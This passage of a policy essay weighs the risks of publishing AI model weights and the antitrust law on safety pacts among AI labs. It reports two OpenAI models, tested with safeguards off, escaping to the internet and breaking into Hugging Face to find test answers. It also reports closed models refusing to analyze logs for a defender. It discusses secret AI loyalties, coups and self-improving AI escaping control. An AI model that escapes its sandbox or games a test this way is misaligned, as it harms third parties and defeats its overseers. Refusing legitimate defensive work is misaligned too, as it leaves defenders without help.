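That plan is reasonable for a closed model, whose developer can change the safeguards after the first warning, but poor for published weights, because copies would remain available after everyone had learned that they were dangerous. It also assumes that the first harmful case would be small enough to serve as a warning, which might be true of a poisoning but not of a contagious disease.

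Zuckerberg also proposes approving new treatments faster and limiting the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than limiting knowledge. Both would help whichever models people use. How much they would help depends on whether weapons require rare materials or equipment, which he and Amodei disagree about. If they do, governments can control those and worry less about models. But if common materials and equipment are enough, knowledge is one of the few remaining obstacles, and a model that supplies it removes much of the protection.

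### What many eyes can find

The claim about many eyes comes from open-source software, where strangers can read the code and report mistakes. The signatories of the letter that Microsoft organized apply it to AI, and want a broad community to examine models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly argues that anyone can scrutinize an open system, while only the developer's staff can see inside a closed one.

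In practice, a problem can go unnoticed even when many people are able to look for it. In 2014 researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, free software that a large share of websites used for encryption. Anyone could have read the code, but the flaw had been there for two years. Openness helps if enough skilled people look, if they report what they find rather than exploit it, and if the repair reaches users.

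Each of these is harder with AI models. A programmer can read a line of code and see what it does, but nobody can read trillions of weights that way. Researchers have to infer what a model does from experiments and methods that only partly explain its internal calculations. Kapoor and colleagues add that open weights allow outsiders to evaluate a model but don't guarantee that anyone will, and that some questions, such as where a model's biases come from, also require the training data.

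CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, noted in an early overview of the debate that publishing a model lets more people find and fix problems, but also lets more people exploit them or remove the safety features. When researchers find a dangerous flaw, the developer can release a better version, but people who want the flaw can keep the old one. The argument that public scrutiny makes models safer is therefore strongest for accidental faults, such as a medical model's mistakes about a rare disease, because users want the corrected version. It is much weaker for abilities that some users want and others fear.

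### A few who seize power and one who does harm

The worst outcome of concentrated control would be a small group using AI to take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Advanced AI might make those people unnecessary. A president could replace them with AI systems loyal only to the president. The head of an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty that security tests miss and that appears only after the military has adopted them. A few insiders could also keep for themselves the best AI for hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design.

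Open weights reduce exclusive access, provided that the developer doesn't hold back something much better. They also let outsiders look for secret loyalties, though they might miss a well-hidden one. But open weights could make it easier to replace soldiers and officials with loyal machines, because a president whose AI supplier refused to help could retrain an open model to obey. Davidson and his co-authors want AI projects to share their best systems with several stakeholders and audit them for secret loyalties, and they want governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, all of which can be done without releasing weights to the public.

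Concentrated control also creates single points of failure, where one fault affects everybody. Kapoor and colleagues compare this with Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that exposed a huge number of machines because so many contained similar chips. Open models can reduce this danger if people choose different ones. But if a hundred thousand fine-tuned models come from the same base model, many may share its faults, and no one can repair them all at once.

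States can abuse AI whether or not model weights are open. Amodei's main fear is an authoritarian government with models stronger than America's, and he writes that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese military and security services. Publishing another developer's weights would do little to stop that. Open weights could also help a repressive government that has no frontier lab, although they could help its citizens get around censorship too.

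The opposite danger is that one person among many does enormous harm. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the general argument by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning it destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to require scarce materials and a large industrial effort. If anyone could have made one at home from ordinary materials, a few people could have destroyed many cities, even though most people are peaceful.

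Some invented numbers show why the count matters. Suppose that each holder of a dangerous technology has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. With 10 holders and then with 10,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10 ≈ 0.1%

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

Giving more people a model makes a coup harder, because the plotters have to overcome everyone who can resist, but it also raises the chance of a catastrophe that one holder could cause alone. If the model can't help anyone cause such a catastrophe, more holders don't add to this risk.

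Bostrom hypothesizes, but does not claim to know, that technological development will eventually make such devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance. He considers surveillance of everyone as one possible remedy, and acknowledges that it could itself lead to tyranny. Anyone who trusts a government with such powers has to worry about the kind of coup that Davidson and his co-authors describe, so neither danger is a reason to ignore the other.

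### Measuring the added risk

By 2024, people had spent a year arguing about open models with little agreement on what would count as evidence. Kapoor and colleagues proposed to measure marginal risk, the risk an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. Their test has six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
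2. Establish how great the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish which defenses already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defenses could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the test to seven studies of misuse and judged the analysis incomplete in six. They then worked through two cases themselves. For fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk, because open image generators had already caused documented harm, ran on ordinary phones and laptops, and let non-experts do what had once required skill. For finding flaws in software, they found a low marginal risk. They knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same tools.

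The finding about software depended on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defense would not shift dramatically as models improved. By 2026 the last assumption looked doubtful. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, summarizes results from ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 120.

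Those models are closed, and open ones, including Kimi K3, were still well behind. But K3's safeguards did not block requests for help with attacks when the British and American government institutes tested it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3's limited ability was therefore the main constraint on attackers using it, and the next open model may well be more capable.

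The evidence on biology was more reassuring, at least for the models of the time. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding dangerous information. In 2025 OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology, to see what a determined attacker might achieve with them. The resulting models answered long written questions well but were much worse than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Another open model already performed about as well, so OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little risk.

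That conclusion may have been correct, but the method can miss risk that builds up over many releases. If every developer compares its model with the best open one available, each may truthfully report a small increase in danger while the total keeps growing. Twenty releases that each raised the danger by 5 percent would multiply it by about 2.7. Kapoor and colleagues allow for other baselines, and a fixed one, such as the world before any open model reached a certain ability, would show the total increase.

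They also acknowledge that their test doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of, and they left out scenarios in which AI itself takes over. The test is still a good way to find out what people disagree about, but it helps much less with a release whose worst consequences would be unprecedented and permanent.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

One of the assumptions, that defenders have better access to the best tools, failed in July 2026, when two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was running the ExploitGym test on them with the usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The models reached the open internet through a previously unknown flaw in supporting software, then inferred that Hugging Face might store the test answers. OpenAI (2026) attributes this behavior to an extreme focus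 on solving the test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI monitoring and had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine. The closed models it tried first refused to analyze the logs because they were full of real attack commands, so it ran an open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on its own computers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis took hours instead of days, and no stolen passwords or attack data left its systems.

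The episode gave supporters of open weights a useful example. Willison called it the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was harming software security. Brookings reports that Claude Opus and Fable were the models that refused, and argues that safeguards on closed models can themselves create security problems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and called for every defender to have broad access to AI.

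Zuckerberg also used the episode but overstated it, writing that companies such as Hugging Face had relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities. Hugging Face says it used GLM-5.2 to analyze the attack, and lists the repair separately without crediting any model. It also writes that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," and recommends that other defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

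People who worry about losing control of AI drew other lessons. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) called the breach a sign that capable models can be dangerous even when tested for defensive purposes. OpenAI mainly concluded that safeguards have to keep pace with models' abilities. It tightened its controls and added Hugging Face to a program that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work.

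On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which names the incident as an example. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the draft is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so the incident did not inspire the bill. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. A developer could not do this to copies of an open model on other people's machines. Supporters of open weights see that as part of the appeal, because one official with the power to order shutdowns could also use it against the government's critics.

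The incident is weaker evidence about releasing frontier models than either side suggests. The more capable model was an internal prototype OpenAI never meant to release, so even a company that published all its products would have kept it private. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the model, which would have achieved little if the weights had been public. Outsiders did need more information. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that CSET's director, Helen Toner, asked OpenAI to share far more details so that others could learn from them. OpenAI could give investigators that information without publishing the model, and it has since brought in two outside research groups to assess what happened.

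The episode is a reason for defenders to have a good open model ready. A program for approved users might have helped Hugging Face, but the company joined OpenAI's only after the attack, and would still have had to send sensitive logs to another company. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the work, though it trailed the frontier by several months. This supports keeping such models available, but it is a much weaker reason to publish the strongest hacking model in the world.

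### Defense without a central guard

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, takes a position between trusting everyone with dangerous technology and appointing someone to control it. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposes speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. He calls this d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. Cleaner indoor air, for instance, slows the spread of any airborne disease, whether or not the authorities know who released it. Vaccines, early outbreak detection and more secure software work similarly. In Bostrom's terms, they reduce the damage that one person can do, so the world needs less surveillance to prevent it.

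Many supporters and critics of open weights could agree to this proposal. But installing a new ventilation system in a public building takes years, while a model can spread in an afternoon. Some tools also help attackers as well as defenders, such as programs that find security flaws. The proposal therefore works best if the defenses are in place first, and it doesn't address what a developer should do if a dangerous model is ready before the defenses are.

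Buterin addressed this problem in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). If making people legally liable for harm weren't enough, he would consider building a means to cut the world's available industrial-scale compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical time. Large AI chips would need regular authorization from several international bodies, and it would be impossible to authorize some chips without authorizing all of them. The design shows that a system for slowing AI doesn't have to let its operators stop only their rivals, though governments might not agree to it.

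Others want to make the open models themselves safer. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, acknowledges the risks of open weights but opposes a ban, because Chinese models would keep spreading and the United States would have less influence over their safety. He wants American researchers to develop safeguards that are hard to remove, and ways to strip out hacking and biological abilities before release. The government would promise in advance to pay for open models that met its performance and safety criteria.

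Amodei also sees promise in training methods that could make open models safer, including work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio. AISI cautions that no current approach guarantees safety, though combining several could reduce the risk. Removing abilities can also block legitimate uses. A version of GLM-5.2 without hacking knowledge would have been useless to Hugging Face. Removing dangerous biological knowledge seems easier to justify, because few users need it and those who do could apply for access to a closed model.

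### When one AI improves itself

Zuckerberg acknowledges a weakness in his idea of a balance of power. An AI system that can improve itself might find ways to get 100 times as much out of each unit of computing power. He says such a system could then have more effective computing power than everyone else combined, even if it ran on a fraction of the world's compute.

The fraction could be very small. If one lab had 2 percent of the world's compute and made it 100 times as productive, it would have 200 effective units against 98 for everybody else. Even with 1 percent, it would have 100 against 99. No group of rivals with ordinary AI could check such a lab, or the system itself if the lab had lost control of it.

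Publishing the improved model might restore the balance for a while. Everyone else would get the same efficiency, so power would again depend on who owned the chips. But the lab would have to publish just when secrecy was most valuable, and if the system kept improving, the published version would soon be out of date. Anyone with enough compute could also start their own self-improving system, and some would be careless about its goals.

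Zuckerberg hopes that several labs will reach this point at about the same time. He also wants Meta, other labs and cloud companies to build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting most of it to people's own goals. He writes that if a system shows signs of harmful behavior, the labs should "coordinate and adjust appropriately."

These answers rely on a handful of compute owners keeping their word, although his essay begins from distrust of power in a few hands. The owners would also be under pressure to break their word, because he expects any lab that doesn't give its AI substantial compute for self-improvement to fall behind. Competition is his main source of safety, but in the most dangerous case he asks competitors to cooperate. Someone who accepts his whole essay therefore can't consistently reject every agreement among the leading labs. This doesn't refute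 him, since competition could still work well until that case arises.

### How capability and compute change the answer

Open weights lower some dangers and raise others, so there is no single answer to whether they make AI safer.

| Danger | Likely effect of publishing weights | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A company or government cuts people off | Lowers it | Users may be unable to run the model |
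| A small group has exclusive use of powerful AI | Lowers it somewhat | The group may keep a better model or far more compute |
| One fault affects everybody | Lowers it if people use different models | Most people may build on the same one |
| A state secretly builds AI for war or repression | Hardly changes it | The state may use the published model as a starting point |
| Criminals break into computers | Raises it at first, and may lower it later | Defenders may install repairs quickly |
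| Someone causes a pandemic | Raises it if the model gives real help | Governments may control the necessary materials |
| A self-improving AI escapes control | Probably raises it | Few people may have enough compute to run one |

The case for publishing a model's weights is strong when the model can't help anyone do severe harm, because the dangers in the lower rows are then negligible. Most of the models people download are of this kind. For a model that is very good at hacking, a delay may be enough. Defenders could use it first to repair the most important systems, and the developer could publish the weights once other models had made the ability common. A delay of a few months would not be enough for a model that would substantially help someone cause a pandemic, because the world would still not have a vaccine. Until much better defenses exist, its developer should not publish the weights,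 even if keeping them closed leaves a few people with more power than they ought to have.

The distribution of compute affects both the risks and the benefits of publishing a model. When a model needs a large data center, fewer criminals can use it, but so can fewer of the people who might check a powerful lab. Both groups grow as chips improve and developers make smaller models more capable. Even if few people can run a model today, a lab can't assume it is safe to publish, because the same file may run on much cheaper machines in a few years.

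## When a safety agreement among rivals is a cartel

A lab can decide on its own to keep a dangerous model's weights private, but it can't stop its competitors from training a similar one. Stopping them requires an agreement among the labs or a law that binds them all. American antitrust law is harsh on agreements among competitors to hold back a product, even if the competitors believe they are protecting the public.

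Competitors who make such an agreement for their own benefit have formed a cartel. If the only three bakers in a town agree to bake fewer loaves, bread becomes scarce and all three can charge more. They can also agree to stop improving their bread. Each then saves the cost of trying new recipes without fear of losing customers to a better baker.

Courts look more at what the members of a safety agreement agreed to do than at their motives, so an agreement can break the law even if everyone who signed it was sincere. People who call such an agreement a cartel, however, usually mean that its members are after money.

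### How courts apply the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels since 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade." Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so the courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. They have two ways of deciding what is unreasonable, which the antitrust researcher Nicholas Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

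Judges condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", including those among competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement exists, the defendants can't argue that their prices were fair or that they had a good reason. Courts have seen so many of these agreements do harm that they no longer examine each one.

Judges weigh most other agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then point to a benefit for competition, such as a product that none of them could have made alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefit. Defendants usually win these cases, so the judge's choice between the two methods matters a great deal.

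People who win an antitrust suit can collect three times their losses. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever the federal government decides. A promise from the Justice Department to leave the labs alone would therefore only partly protect them.

### Why slower progress can count as less output

A pause in development limits output even if labs keep selling their existing models, because customers also pay for a steady supply of better ones. Labs keep improving their models in large part because they fear losing those customers, and an agreement to improve more slowly removes that fear. Felstead describes a coordinated pause as, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

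The car industry provides two precedents. In 1969 the US government accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to hold back equipment that reduces exhaust pollution. The companies settled, so no court ruled on the accusation. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission treated this limit on technical progress as a cartel even though the three companies hadn't fixed any prices.

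Unlike the carmakers, who held back a technology that protected people, AI labs would hold back one that might endanger them. The moral difference is large, but it may not help the labs much in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, and the engineers could not ask a judge to decide otherwise for their profession.

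Labs that say racing is too dangerous would be making much the same argument. They would do better to argue that their agreement helps competition. A common safety test, for example, might let customers compare models on safety, so that labs would have to compete on it. A pause is harder to defend this way.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the labs. Judges also tend to condemn outright only the kinds of agreement they know well, and an AI pause is new. But the prospect of years of litigation, with the risk of triple damages, could deter a lab from joining even a pause that a court would eventually have allowed.

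### Sharing, testing, pausing and capping

Sharing safety findings is the easiest kind of agreement to defend. If Google tells OpenAI about a prompt that defeats its safeguards, both companies can fix their models, and neither has promised to sell less. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead points to a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats. He sees some merit in the argument that it also covers safety research, but would like Congress to say so explicitly.

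Labs in a safety agreement may learn too much about each other's plans. A lab that warns others about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model also reveals what it is about to launch. Competitors who know each other's schedules can all slow down without agreeing to. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead suspects the labs may have been worried about regulators.

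Courts would probably judge a common testing standard under the rule of reason too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) collected opinions from antitrust experts. One thought a standards organization might be able to address safety under current law. Another warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that shut out competitors.

In 1980, a fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring in buildings, so makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. They argued that plastic pipe was a fire hazard, and some of them may have believed it. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to grant one of the companies antitrust immunity. An AI standard could exclude open weights just as effectively. If it required developers to be able to withdraw any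 model, even a harmless open-weight translation program would fail.

A coordinated pause is riskier, though the risk depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which labs test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other labs, which stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

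If each lab decides on its own to stop, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but other labs may not follow. If the labs sign a contract to stop together, a court could condemn it outright. Felstead considers a third version easier to defend, in which each lab contracts separately with the same outside auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Even then, one lab's failed test would keep another lab's product off the market. Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause work, but they also make it easy for a plaintiff to prove that an agreement exists.

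On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before moving from each limit to the next. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

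Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose that a model had to predict three words in a row and gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities:

1 ÷ (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(1/3) = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a ceiling on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

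Such a ceiling would be hard to defend in an antitrust case, because competitors would be agreeing on the highest quality any of them may sell. Altman and Brockman could reply that a lab can pass each limit by proving its safeguards, which makes the limit more like a safety test than a quota. That reply is weaker if the labs judge one another's proof, because a lab with a better model would then need its competitors' permission to sell it.

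Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered on December 4 in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text. If Kaplan is right, labs could stay below the ceiling while building more dangerous models, and customers would lose some competition without becoming much safer.

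### What happens when outsiders keep going

These limits apply only to the labs that accept them. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading labs are four months ahead of everyone else, which is about the average lag Epoch AI found between open and closed models. The leaders pause for six months, while the outsiders keep advancing at their old rate. The table shows each group's position in months of progress at that rate, starting from where the outsiders are now. In the last column, the outsiders move at half that rate.

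| Months into the pause | Leaders | Outsiders at the old rate | Outsiders at half the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

If the outsiders keep progressing at the old rate, they catch up after four months and are two months ahead when the pause ends. The leaders would probably abandon the pause before then.

The half-speed column is more realistic if the outsiders rely on distilling the leaders' models, because the leaders release nothing new to copy during a pause. If that halves the outsiders' speed, they are still a month behind when the pause ends. They have to make four months of progress in six, so the pause fails only if they keep more than two-thirds of their old speed. In an intermediate case, the outsiders could keep distilling the models already on sale, catch up after four months, and then get stuck, so the leaders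 would lose their advantage without being overtaken.

It is hard to know which case is closest to the truth. The White House's accusation that Moonshot copied Anthropic's Fable suggests that distillation helps, but doesn't show how much. Outsiders with their own researchers and plenty of chips could also find other ways to improve.

The same arithmetic limits how much time the leaders can gain by slowing down instead of stopping. Suppose a dangerous level of ability is 12 months of progress ahead of the outsiders and eight months ahead of the leaders. At the old rate, the leaders would reach it in eight months and the outsiders in 12. By slowing down, the leaders can delay the first dangerous model by at most four months, because the outsiders will have built one after 12. If the outsiders moved at half speed, they would need 24 months, and the leaders could delay it by up to 16.

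A pause that leaves outsiders free helps them and soon fails. To last, it must bind them too, which requires somebody with the power to make them comply. A government could cut off their chips, require a license for large training runs, or forbid them to publish weights. Supporters of open weights fear these powers most.

The dilemma is less severe when the pause is shorter than the participants' lead over outsiders, or when the outsiders are also frightened and want to join. A government can also limit its own discretion, as it would under Vitalik Buterin's all-or-nothing system for authorizing AI chips. But if a well-equipped outsider refuses to join, compulsion is still necessary.

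The example also weakens one version of the cartel charge. A voluntary pause that lets outsiders catch up is a poor way to make money. The leaders would save billions of dollars on training for a few months and then face stronger competitors. They would profit much more reliably if they paused together and the government held back everyone else. Labs that ask for both should expect more suspicion than labs that ask only for permission to talk.

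### Amodei's essay and the replies

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed a slowdown for two reasons. First, AI had become much better at helping to build the next generation of AI, so progress had sped up sharply since the summer. Second, the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

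Amodei did not ask labs to stop training. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders confirming that they had done so. His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks.
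3. Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

The second step raises the antitrust problem. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wrote that government mediation would help and that the companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations.

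He also wrote that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." A sincere lab needs that assurance because if it slowed down alone, its customers would leave for a faster competitor. A cartel offers its members the same assurance, so a judge could not easily tell from that sentence whether he was describing a safety agreement or a cartel.

Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, both responded favorably. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was about to sell shares to the public and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that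 Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale. Anthropic's interests are a good reason not to let it set the pace, though they don't refute the case for slowing down.

Two days after the essay appeared, Altman went further than Amodei, saying that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

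Mark Zuckerberg refused to join, citing legal liability and the importance of competition, according to *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026). Both reasons fit his August essay, but there he also wanted labs to coordinate if a self-improving system began to behave harmfully. He and Amodei therefore disagree partly about whether it is time to coordinate. Zuckerberg also has a commercial reason to refuse. Meta's best models trail those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so Meta would be one of the outsiders that catch up in the pause example.

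### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in federal court in Northern California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages, a court order against the agreement and a jury trial. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the people harmed as paying subscribers, who would get less improvement for the same monthly fee.

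The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." On their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, the favorable replies were the acceptance, and Lehane's remark was the confirmation. They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows intent.

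The antitrust objection to these agreements doesn't depend on showing that the companies are faking their concern about safety. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Professional Engineers*, even a sincere concern would be a weak defense.

Still, their case has two gaps. A public call for everyone to slow down is not an agreement to do so. The same day, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, defended the industry's new emphasis on safety as responsible rather than self-interested. Constantin notes that neither Microsoft nor Meta had publicly accepted Amodei's proposal, and the plaintiffs sued neither. Companies also have a constitutional right to ask the government to change the law, including by granting an exemption. Lehane's remark is stronger evidence because it describes contact among competitors, but a court would need to know whether they were sharing safety findings or setting limits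 on each other's progress.

To collect damages, the plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement harmed them, even if a court condemned it outright. They would have to persuade a jury that a subscription bought in the fall of 2026 would have included a better model if the companies had never talked, which would be hard while models were still improving quickly.

When the suit first made the news, no judge had yet decided whether the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, would amount to an illegal agreement. The case may influence the labs whatever the outcome. If a request for legal permission can be used as evidence of guilt, companies will learn to ask less openly, which would make their safety work harder for the public to check.

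### A waiver, guidance or a law

The labs first asked for less than an antitrust exemption. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic asking regulators only for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation current law allows. By the fall of 2026 the request had grown, and senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

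The Trump administration was unreceptive. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A moat, in business slang, is whatever keeps competitors away from a company's customers. Amodei had asked in his essay for a narrow exemption covering certain conversations. The difference matters because a waiver for limits on development could change the whole market, whereas one for conversations would have little effect on a competitor's profits or losses.

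Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted AI companies' sincerity because they were asking for both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, since a lab that fears an accident next year might well want to coordinate now and have a law later. But a lab that got both could agree with its largest competitors on how fast to develop AI while the law held back smaller ones.

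Felstead makes the best case for helping the labs cooperate. Competition pushes them to cut corners, he argues, and fear of lawsuits can stop even cooperation that courts would allow. He suggests several remedies:

- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue new guidelines on cooperation among competitors. They withdrew the old ones in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them.
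- Labs could describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review, in which the department tells them how it would apply the law to that plan.
- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It already guarantees many joint research projects a hearing under the rule of reason and can reduce triple damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead would allow restrictions with a demonstrable link to a specific danger, for a limited time and subject to review.
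- Congress could require labs to stop when their models reach certain dangerous abilities. A company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its competitors.

Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 2026), and recommend a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposed an exemption, though many welcomed guidance. One argued that technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, and that agencies can change guidance more easily. The same expert worried that if judges weighed safety against lost competition, other industries would ask them to weigh their own favorite causes. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law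 gives labs more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

The two sides are closer than words like "ruse" suggest. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, and warns that a mechanism for safety cooperation could become cover for ordinary collusion. He and the critics would probably let labs share most findings about flaws and test models together. They differ mainly over a pause. Felstead wants a narrow change in the law to make one possible, but many of the critics don't trust the labs to run it.

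The critics have the better argument about a waiver, and not only because of prices. A waiver would let a few companies decide how fast AI advances without answering to anyone, which is the kind of concentrated power that worries supporters of open weights. A law requiring a slowdown would restrict more people, including outsiders who never agreed to it, but voters could replace the legislators who passed it, and companies could challenge it in court. Guidance is enough for sharing and testing, but if a pause is worth having, a legislature should order it.

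Amodei seems to have moved in that direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. He called a complete stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable." Legislation would largely solve his antitrust problem. It would also give the government more power over every developer it covered, so supporters of open weights have a new reason to study its details.

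### Telling the two apart

An agreement's legality doesn't show whether it is a cartel in the ordinary sense, because a pause can be illegal even when its signers are sincere, and a waiver can make a selfish pause legal. Four questions are more helpful for telling whether it is one.

| Question | Signs of a safety agreement | Signs of a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | People outside the industry become safer, and members give something up | Members save money or keep prices high |
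| Who may join? | Any developer that meets the safety terms | The companies that already lead |
| Who verifies? | Independent inspectors whose findings have consequences | The members, or inspectors they can dismiss |
| When does it end? | On a fixed date, or when members pass a test set in advance | When the members choose |

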